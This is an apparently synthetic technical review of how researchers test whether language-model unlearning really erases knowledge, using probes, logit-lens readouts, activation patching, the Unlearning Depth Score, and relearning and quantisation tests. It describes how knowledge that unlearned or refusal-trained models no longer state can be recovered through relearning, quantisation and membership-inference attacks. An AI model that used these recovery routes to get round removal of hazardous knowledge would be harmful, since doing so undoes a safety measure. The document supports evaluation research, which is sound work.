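Researchers examine a model's activations to look for information that the model holds but no longer writes or uses. A language model keeps a list of usually a few thousand numbers for each token, and each layer in turn adds its output to those numbers. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Researchers can train a classifier on hidden states, translate them into words, or copy them into another run of a model.

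### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is the simplest kind of classifier. To find out whether a model can still tell true statements about light from false ones, researchers could run several hundred statements through it and record the hidden state at each statement's last token, always from the same layer. They would then fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here h is the hidden state, w · h multiplies each of its numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The result of the test is the probe's accuracy on statements left out of its training.

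A probe's high accuracy shows that the hidden states of true and false statements differ, but not that the model uses the difference. In the 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues explain how a hidden state can contain a difference that the model doesn't use. A model multiplies its last hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If "bend", "absorb" and "reflect" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and adding 5 to all three scores changes nothing. A hidden state can therefore encode a fact in a direction that raises every score equally. A probe could detect the fact, but the model's output would be the same without it.

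Low probe accuracy is just as hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the information may be missing, or it may be there in a form that a linear classifier can't read. A researcher may also have probed the wrong layer or token.

A more flexible probe can find more information in a model's activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate copy of the output matrix for each layer and used these copies as decoders to generate text. One of their questions, based on a news article, was about the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, a Llama 2 model answered 2004, but the decoder trained on layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005.

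This is good evidence that information survived in that case, but average scores from such decoders are harder to interpret. The researchers trained each decoder on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. TOFU has twenty questions per invented author, so the training portion probably included other answers about the same people, and the decoder could have learned from those. The main results compare unlearned models with the original. Decoders trained on a model that had never seen the forget set would show how much a decoder can produce when the model's parameters hold nothing learned from that set.

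### Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe has found information in a model's hidden states or simply learned the task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, a language model released in 2018, to label each word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in all sentences, so "run" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the labels. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

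| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy on the real labels. But the neural network learned the random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. The control can also change which layer seems to hold the information. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

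Control tasks also have a weakness, because they assume that hidden states contain nothing useful for a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. It tested a probing method that other evidence suggested was unlikely to learn a task by itself, and the method still reached 74% on random labels. Each word keeps its random label, so a hidden state that identifies the word already supplies much of what the probe needs.

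For unlearning, training a probe on random labels helps to show whether the probe is too flexible, but not what a model would know without the forget set. Measuring that requires applying the same probe to a model retrained without the forget set.

### Reading a layer through the output vocabulary

The second test needs no training. Researchers take a hidden state from an intermediate layer and apply the model's output matrix to it, as if that layer were the last. This ranks every token in the vocabulary. After the words "Refract means to", an unlearned model might rank "bend" first at layer 20 and "reflect" first at the final layer. That would suggest that the model still retrieves the original word and that later layers override it.

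The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to its intermediate layers. This assumes that those layers store information in the same format as the final layer. If unlearning rotates the hidden states, the logit lens can give meaningless predictions for a layer whose information is intact. It also shows only next-token predictions, so a high rank for "bend" doesn't show whether the model has linked the word to refraction or is just predicting a common verb.

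### Copying a hidden state into another run

Activation patching tests whether a network can use a hidden state. Researchers record the state in one run, the donor, and insert it at the same layer of another run, the recipient. The recipient's remaining layers then run on the inserted state, and the researchers measure how the output changes.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used patching on models that had not undergone unlearning. They took hidden states from a written chain of thought and inserted them, one at a time, at the end of a prompt that asked the same model for a direct answer. Across 25 sets of questions, the correct answer followed from 17% of the states in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 28% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

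Some of these successes must be luck, especially on yes-or-no questions, but luck is a poor explanation for the successes on a set of arithmetic problems where Llama's direct answers were right only 0.4% of the time. In one of these problems, the chain ended with 80, yet some of its hidden states led to the correct answer, 48. The chain's activations contained usable information that didn't determine the answer the model wrote. Using a different causal test, *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) found that written reasoning often has only a weak influence on the answer.

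A successful patch also doesn't show where a fact is stored. *TULIP* (2026) copied a single hidden state from a model trained on the forget set into a model that wasn't. The second model then produced the target token for every example. From the patched layer on, the network seems mainly to carry an already chosen token to the output, so it must have used the stored fact in earlier layers.

### How the Unlearning Depth Score works

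In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo use patching to measure forgetting. They use three models: the full model, trained on everything; a model retrained without the forget set; and the unlearned model. The full model always receives the patched hidden states, because it was trained on the facts and can decode them from a hidden state that still encodes them.

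The test covers a short phrase in each answer, such as a name or a genre. All three models receive the same question and the correct answer under teacher forcing. At one layer, the researchers replace the full model's hidden states at the positions from which it predicts the phrase's tokens. They then measure how much the log-probability of those tokens falls on average.

They do this first with the retrained model as donor, which gives a fall D₁ for each layer. A large D₁ means that the full model's hidden states at that layer contain something the retrained model's lack. Layers with a D₁ of 0.05 or less drop out. With the unlearned model as donor, the same procedure gives D₂. For each remaining layer,

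erased share = D₂ / D₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the unlearned model's hidden states do as much harm as the retrained model's, the share is 1. If the full model can still read the phrase from them as easily as from its own, the share is 0. The score for one example is an average weighted by D₁:

score = sum of (D₁ × erased share) / sum of D₁

The score for a model is the average over all examples.

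In one example, the answer stated that an invented author mainly wrote historical fiction. The unlearned model was trained with IdkDPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answers. The table gives the results for every second layer from layer 7 to layer 15, the last layer. The final column shows the results of the same calculation for the vocabulary readout.

| Layer | D₁ (retrained donor) | D₂ (unlearned donor) | Erased share, patching | Erased share, vocabulary readout |
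|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

The weighted average for these five layers is 0.862 / 4.249, or 0.20. The published score, which includes every layer, is 0.209, compared with 0.801 for the vocabulary readout. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning had distorted the middle layers' hidden states so that the output matrix could no longer decode them, although the full model's later layers still could.

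The two methods agree at layer 15 because only the output step follows it. A fall of 0.436 there means each token keeps about 65% of its probability on average, compared with 18% for the retrained donor. If unlearning left the output matrix largely unchanged, length-normalised sequence probability would have given nearly the same warning. The vocabulary readout was the test that failed in this example.

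Two late layers, 13 and 15, account for 71% of the total weight in the table, and the earliest layers don't count at all. That may be because the researchers patch only the positions that predict the phrase. After an early patch, the full model can still look up the genre from the author's name in the untouched question. A low score therefore shows that usable information reaches the positions that predict the phrase, but not which parameters supply it.

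A high score can also mislead. Hidden states full of noise would lower the phrase's probability at least as much as the retrained model's hidden states do. Because the score is capped at 1, this would look like perfect forgetting. The researchers recommend checking the model's general abilities alongside the score.

### Methods that look successful from outside

Lee, Kim and Jo compared their depth score with an output score based on membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's output probabilities whether a text was in its training data. An output score of 1 means that the attacks work as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained one. The table gives five of the eight methods they tested on TOFU, each at the settings that looked best when the depth score was ignored.

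| Method | Output score | Unlearning Depth Score |
|---|---|---|
| AltPO (trains the model to prefer an invented answer) | 0.952 | 0.816 |
| NPO | 0.875 | 0.619 |
| SimNPO (NPO without the original model as a reference) | 0.816 | 0.739 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.789 | 0.515 |
| UNDIAL (trains the model on lowered scores for the correct tokens) | 0.091 | 0.871 |

NPO scores better than SimNPO when judged by its outputs, but it leaves more information in the model's internal activations. Adding the depth score to the selection rule led to a higher learning rate for NPO, and its depth score rose by about 0.2. UNDIAL shows the reverse pattern. Its low output score does not necessarily mean that it forgot little, because a model can also differ from the retrained one by assigning unnaturally low probabilities.

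Refusal training left the most knowledge in the model. IdkNLL trains a model to answer "I don't know", so someone reading its answers might think the facts are gone. One such model had an average depth score of only 0.076. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and less than 0.05 on every other type, including those answered with a name or book title.

The researchers suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of negation of "yes", and so changes deeper layers. Teacher forcing is another possible explanation. "Yes" is the first word of an answer, which is where the model has learned to refuse. A name comes after words the test has supplied, such as "The author's full name is", so the model is already past the point where it would refuse. This would also explain why the score is so low for facts the model would never state unprompted.

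Earlier studies had also found information in unlearned models that the models no longer wrote. Around 2024, researchers did this by training probes as part of broader robustness tests, and by translating parameters from the feed-forward blocks into vocabulary to look for "knowledge traces". *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) later tried to restore lost content with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features, and concluded that most approximate unlearning methods suppress information without deleting it.

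### Relearning as indirect evidence

Training the unlearned model a little more can also reveal stored information. If it regains a fact faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, some information about the fact must have remained. Psychologists have used the same idea, called savings, to study human memory since the nineteenth century.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent with a KL term on a 6-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and one pass of training on the forget set brought it back to about 77%. Any model would learn something from that pass, so the recovery needs to be compared with the gain in a model that had never seen the text.

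Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how closely models could continue news articles from the forget set, then gave each unlearned model 75 updates on a small part of that set. The updates raised the score from 0.3 to 41.5 for the model unlearned with NPO, and from 13.9 to 78.9 for the one unlearned with SimNPO. The original model had scored 56.3, so at least some of the SimNPO model's rise must be new learning.

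One remedy is to leave the answers out of the retraining data. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained models on paragraphs that discussed the erased concept without answering the test questions, and treated any recovery as a sign of suppression. This test is stronger, although a model might still work out some answers from the paragraphs. Even loosely related text can bring content back. *BLUR* (2025) reports larger effects when the text overlaps more with the forget set, whereas *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that sentence form matters more than topic. In its experiments, sentences with the same structure about different people restored forgotten answers, while differently worded text about the same people did not.

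*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) makes the most careful comparison, though it studies ordinary forgetting instead of unlearning. Zhou taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", and trained a control version on the same names just as often but never together. Zhou then trained both versions on thousands of other facts until the first had lost most of its advantage.

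When Zhou taught the fact again, the version that had learned it before needed about 0.7 fewer updates, or 18% fewer than the roughly four needed for a completely new fact. A third version, which had first learned a wrong element, showed no advantage over the control, so familiarity with the question doesn't seem to explain the faster relearning. The effect is small, though, and the forgetting was incomplete.

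Relearning can also show when the information starts to disappear. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before 100 updates, but its hidden states still represented French sentences normally. If French returned to the training data at this stage, the model recovered it immediately. After about 100 updates, the hidden states began to degrade and relearning became much harder.

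In experiments with an artificial grammar, they traced the fast change in behaviour to a consistent push from the training data, and the slow change in representations to accumulated random noise. The time needed was inversely proportional to the learning rate for behaviour and to its square for representations. At a third of the learning rate, the behaviour took three times as long to disappear and the representations nine times as long. Tutek and colleagues make only five updates per reasoning step, which on this account would leave the representations largely intact. But their loss function targets specific words directly, so the comparison is rough.

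Failure to relearn doesn't prove erasure either. Xu and colleagues found settings in which accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set stayed low after relearning, which points to lasting damage to the whole model.

### Why a reasoning step is harder to test

Most evidence about unlearning from models' internal activations concerns short facts, and few studies have probed reasoning traces after unlearning. Maccoby and Wang define success by the traces and answers a model generates. Even R²MU, which changes the activations on reasoning text, was tested mainly on what the models then wrote. Lee, Kim and Jo leave multi-step reasoning as an open question for their score.

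A probe needs many examples with the same label, so researchers who probe ordinary reasoning predict broad categories. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, for instance, uses labels such as whether a step adds, subtracts or multiplies. "Refract means to bend light" is a more specific claim, and a probe that recognises definitions would not show whether the model had forgotten this one. Hidden states from the same chain are also strongly correlated, so a probe could succeed by recognising the question if a chain's states appeared in both the training and test data. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore kept all the states from each chain in one set or the other.

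Vocabulary readout suits single tokens. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) used it on models that reason in hidden states instead of text, but only for problems in which every number was a single, unique token. The researchers still had to change the numbers in the prompt to check that a candidate step was real. A definition has no equally simple check, because its meaning depends on how several words relate to each other.

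The position in the text where the hidden states are tested also matters. Once "Refract means to bend light" is in the context, the hidden states will reflect those words whether or not the parameters still hold the definition. A test of the parameters has to come earlier, such as at the end of the question or just before "bend". But the model may not have retrieved the definition by the end of the question, and just before "bend", the words "Refract means to" already reveal much of it.

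The Unlearning Depth Score would also need a replacement for its retrained model. Without one, researchers can still measure D₂. On TOFU, ranking 150 unlearned models by average D₂ gave almost the same order as ranking them by the full score (rank correlation 0.994). But those models had all unlearned the same facts. Different reasoning steps would have different values of D₁, so the same D₂ could mean nearly complete loss for one step and very little loss for another.

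A second donor that had unlearned an irrelevant sentence would be a partial substitute. Researchers could patch activations from each donor into the original model just before "bend" and compare how far the word's probability falls. A larger fall with the first donor would show that unlearning the definition had removed more than general disturbance does, but not how closely that donor resembled a model that had never learned the definition.

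## Testing the measures on models whose training is known

If an unlearned model gives a text a low probability but still writes its content, those two results don't establish what it retains. To find out which metrics to trust, researchers need models whose knowledge is already known. They can train some models with the forget set and others without it, then check which metrics distinguish the two groups.

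### Models with and without the knowledge

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics this way in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 60 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, the dataset about 200 invented authors, and treated 20 of these authors as the forget set.

Half of the models learned the facts about those 20 authors from the original answers, from paraphrased answers or from biographies. The other half learned only about the remaining 180 authors. Some of these models were also trained on text that left out the facts, either wrong answers to the questions about the 20 authors or biographies of real celebrities. For each version of the data, the researchers used five learning rates and saved the model after five and ten epochs. Both groups include models trained on biographies, so a metric can't succeed just by detecting that format.

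The separation score measures how well a metric distinguishes the groups, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC). This equals the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A perfect metric scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Length-normalised probability scored 0.82, so it ranked the models correctly in about 740 of the 900 pairs.

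With 30 models in each group, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.055, even if the models are independent. They are not fully independent, because each training run produced two of them. Small differences between metrics are therefore weak evidence that one metric is better than another.

### Quantisation and relearning

A metric could separate these models well and still miss knowledge that unlearning has only hidden. To test for this, Dorna and colleagues altered unlearned models and checked whether the metric's score rose. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and, for each metric, any models that it did not classify as having forgotten.

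The first alteration was quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so most parameters have to be rounded. If 0.10 and 0.20 are neighbouring values and unlearning has moved a parameter from 0.13 to 0.12, quantisation turns both into 0.10 and cancels the change. Quantisation adds no information about the forget set. If a metric indicates more knowledge afterwards, it probably missed some before. The score for quantisation is

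Q = score before / score after, limited to a maximum of 1

If the probability of the forgotten answers rises from 0.30 to 0.50, Q is 0.60. The published equation labels the two scores the other way round, which would penalise a fall instead of a rise, but the paper's explanation supports the version here.

The other alteration was relearning, in this case one epoch of training on the forget set. For comparison, the researchers gave the same training to a model that had never seen the forget set:

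R = rise in the retrained model / rise in the unlearned model, limited to a maximum of 1

If the score rises by 0.20 in the retrained model and 0.40 in the unlearned one, R is 0.50, which suggests that the metric had missed some remaining knowledge.

### Combining the scores

Dorna and colleagues use the harmonic mean, 2xy / (x + y), to combine Q and R into a robustness score, and again to combine that score with separation. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two values. Length-normalised probability had a Q of 0.60 and an R of 0.70, so its robustness is 0.84 / 1.30, or 0.65. Combining this with its separation score of 0.82 gives 0.72, which matches the published overall score.

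The harmonic mean is meant to require a metric to do well on both separation and robustness. The study's example of a useless metric is one that returns the same number for every model. Its robustness score would be a perfect 1, but its separation score would be 0.5, not zero, so its harmonic mean would be 0.67. That is only slightly below the 0.72 for probability and above the scores of two membership tests in the same study. An overall score of 0.7 is therefore much less impressive than it looks, and separation and robustness are more informative when reported separately.

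### Extraction strength

The best overall score in the study, 0.85, went to extraction strength. To calculate it, software supplies the first k tokens of an answer and lets the model continue with greedy decoding. It then finds the smallest k after which the model writes the rest exactly:

extraction strength = 1 − k / (number of tokens in the answer)

If a model needs "Refract means to bend" before it can finish the six-token sentence, k is 4 and extraction strength is 0.33.

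Greedy decoding copies a text only if every token is the model's first choice, so k is the position of the last token that isn't its first choice under teacher forcing. The tokens before that position don't affect the score.

Extraction strength may outrank average probability because many TOFU answers begin with predictable words and end with the fact, as in "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa". A model that has never encountered this author can still predict much of the opening, which raises the average probability. But it will get the name wrong, so its extraction strength will be close to zero.

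Researchers don't always mean the same thing by extraction strength. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) use a language model to invent loss functions for unlearning. They define extraction strength as the highest length-normalised probability of an answer across several prompts designed to extract it. This is a worst-case version of sequence probability that doesn't require the model to reproduce anything.

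The published figures may still follow the older definition, because they come from OpenUnlearning's evaluation protocol. They imply a probability of 0.15 and an extraction strength of 0.07 for a model that had never trained on the forget set. If extraction strength were the highest probability across several extraction prompts, it would be unlikely to fall below the probability after the ordinary question.

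### Twenty metrics compared

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo extended the comparison to 20 metrics. They also used 30 models in each pool, and tested robustness on 150 models unlearned with eight methods. They changed the robustness formulas to penalise falls as well as rises, because quantisation can damage a model's writing and so lower its word overlap with the correct answers. The original formula treated such a fall as perfect robustness. Their versions are

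Q = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

R = 1 − |U − T| / (|U| + |T|)

where U is the change in the unlearned model after relearning and T is the change in the retrained model.

| Metric | Separation | Quantisation | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Vocabulary readout | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
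| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.757 | 0.786 |
| Top-1 match | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.750 | 0.782 |
| Paraphrase probability | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.875 | 0.782 |
| Membership test (average loss) | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.519 | 0.668 | 0.767 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.333 | 0.456 |

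Probability shares fifth place among the 20 metrics. Top-1 match, the share of tokens that are the model's first choice, separates the pools no better than probability. Extraction strength uses the same first-choice predictions but depends on where the last mistake falls, and its separation score is clearly higher. This fits the explanation that averaging over easy tokens hides the missing fact, but neither study tested it.

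The membership test in the table is even more closely related to sequence probability. It takes the logarithm of each answer's length-normalised probability, but then measures how well this number distinguishes forget-set answers from similar answers that were never in the training data. That comparison presumably removes differences in the models' general confidence, which may be why separation rises from 0.816 to 0.902. The three other basic membership tests score between 0.677 and 0.774 overall.

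ROUGE does badly mainly because of relearning. After one epoch of relearning, the unlearned models' word overlap with the correct answers rose much more than the retrained model's. The unlearned models had probably kept information that ROUGE hadn't detected.

The Unlearning Depth Score, which patches activations from the unlearned model into the original one, has the highest overall score. It has an advantage in this test because its scale is based on a retrained model, and the models in the negative pool closely resemble one. But a retrained reference isn't enough by itself to improve separation, which stayed about the same or fell slightly when Lee, Kim and Jo rescaled the membership tests against the same reference.

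The study also tested whether the depth score increases in proportion to the missing knowledge. For 1-billion-parameter models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set, the score was 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. This is a harder test than separation, which requires only that a measure distinguish models with the knowledge from models without it. The study doesn't report a similar test for probability, so its results don't show whether a 40% fall in probability means twice as much forgetting as a 20% fall.

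### Why the truth ratio fell

The truth ratio compares the probabilities of correct and wrong answers. Both studies rescale it so that a higher value indicates more knowledge. It ranked third in *OpenUnlearning*, with an overall score of 0.73, but scored only 0.542 in the 2026 comparison. The fall comes entirely from relearning, where its score dropped from 0.43 to 0.234. Its separation score hardly changed (0.95 and 0.947), and its quantisation score rose. The harmonic mean magnifies the drop in relearning. With ordinary averages at both steps, the truth ratio's overall score in 2026 would be 0.78, close to the 0.80 for probability.

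The new formula alone can't explain the lower relearning score if the unlearned models recovered faster than the retrained model, because it gives higher scores in that case. An old score of 0.43, for example, becomes 0.60. The new formula can lower a model's score only when the truth ratio moves in the same direction as in the retrained model, but by less. If the truth ratio rises by 0.10 in the retrained model and by 0.01 in the unlearned one, the old formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0.18.

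The fall could therefore come from models whose truth ratio barely moved, or from the different set of models. Dorna and colleagues tested robustness on about 400 unlearned models, with a wider range of settings. Neither paper shows which explanation is right, but recalculating the old scores for the 150 newer models would separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the models.

The quantisation score for probability rose from 0.60 to 0.924. The new formula alone would raise it only to 0.75, so the choice of models probably also affected the score. Dorna and colleagues tested quantisation only on models unlearned at their lowest learning rate, where rounding is most likely to cancel the changes. The newer set also includes models unlearned at higher rates.

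### A different order for models that process images

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test of 13 metrics on a 7-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. The model answered questions about people's profiles, such as their profession or birthplace. BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences, ranked first with an overall score of 0.950. The table compares three of the seven metrics that all three studies tested.

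| Metric and score | 2025, text | 2026, text | 2026, images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, separation | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| Probability, overall | 0.72 | 0.786 | 0.887 |
| Truth ratio, separation | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 |
| Truth ratio, overall | 0.73 | 0.542 | 0.896 |
| ROUGE, separation | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| ROUGE, overall | 0.70 | 0.456 | 0.921 |

ROUGE went from one of the worst metrics to the second best, and probability now separated the pools better than the truth ratio did. Chen and colleagues didn't test extraction strength.

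The overall scores aren't on the same scale as the earlier ones, because Chen and colleagues calculate the quantisation score, Q, from an inverted metric, for which a higher value means more forgetting. If the original metric rises from 0.05 to 0.10, Q is 0.50 on OpenUnlearning's scale. The inverted metric falls from 0.95 to 0.90, which gives a Q of 0.95.

The relearning score uses only changes, so inversion doesn't affect it, yet ROUGE scored 0.964 on it. This may be because there was little knowledge to recover. In the paper's comparison of unlearning methods, ROUGE on the forget set was 0.242 for the model before unlearning and 0.207 for a model never trained on that set.

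### What carries over to reasoning steps

The metrics ranked too differently across these studies for us to predict which would work best on a chain of thought. The separation score for probability also doesn't apply directly to efficacy, because these studies compared probabilities across models, whereas efficacy compares the probability of the same step before and after unlearning. Using the original model as a baseline removes some irrelevant differences, but nobody has measured how much this helps.

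The TOFU tests also use more text. Each model's score is an average over 400 answers, which reduces random variation, whereas Tutek and colleagues score one sentence when they unlearn a reasoning step. A metric that ranks 82% of model pairs correctly with 400 answers would probably do worse with one sentence.

Extraction strength might also lose its advantage, because the important word in a reasoning step can come anywhere. In "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example of an object that refracts light", the answer comes first and the last seven words come from the question. If each word is one token and the model misses only "Eyeglasses", extraction strength is still 0.92, which would indicate almost no forgetting even though the model had lost the answer.

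The benefit of using a baseline is more likely to carry over. The membership test improves on plain probability by comparing the target with similar text, much as Mitsuhashi and colleagues compare a real reasoning step with an irrelevant one.

### Building pools from inserted reasoning

No comparable pools exist for steps that a model wrote itself, because nobody knows which models learned their content. Researchers could build pools by inserting invented facts into reasoning traces. For example, they could invent a material called torvite that bends sound, and write traces that use this fact to answer questions. Adapting OpenUnlearning's design would give these training sets:

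| Models with the fact | Models without the fact |
|---|---|
| Traces that include "Torvite bends sound" | Traces about other materials |
| The same traces with that step paraphrased | Traces in which the step gives torvite a false property |
| Articles that state the fact without any reasoning | Articles about unrelated materials |

Five learning rates and two checkpoints for each set would again give 60 models. Researchers could then calculate the sequence probability of the original step, sample new reasoning, probe the activations and compare the separation scores. Models trained on only some of a larger set of invented facts would show whether each measure changes in proportion to how many facts are missing. To test efficacy itself, researchers would need to unlearn the step in the models that have the fact and compare the results with those from models that never had it.

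Those pools would test only whether a measure detects the fact. FF-HARD, the share of questions whose direct answer changes after unlearning, is meant to show whether a model uses the fact. Testing FF-HARD would require two more groups of models that all learn the fact. One group would never see the answers to the test questions, so it would have to work them out using the fact. The other would also memorise the answers, so it could respond without using the fact. FF-HARD should be higher in the first group. Small models may struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning, so the test would need questions that both groups can answer correctly when responding directly.

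A fact that a model learns in a short final stage of training may be easier to remove than the definition of refraction, which appears in many documents. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks of this kind may not reflect how models normally learn or unlearn. A measure that fails on torvite is probably unreliable for refraction too, but success on torvite is weaker evidence that the measure works on reasoning a model wrote itself.
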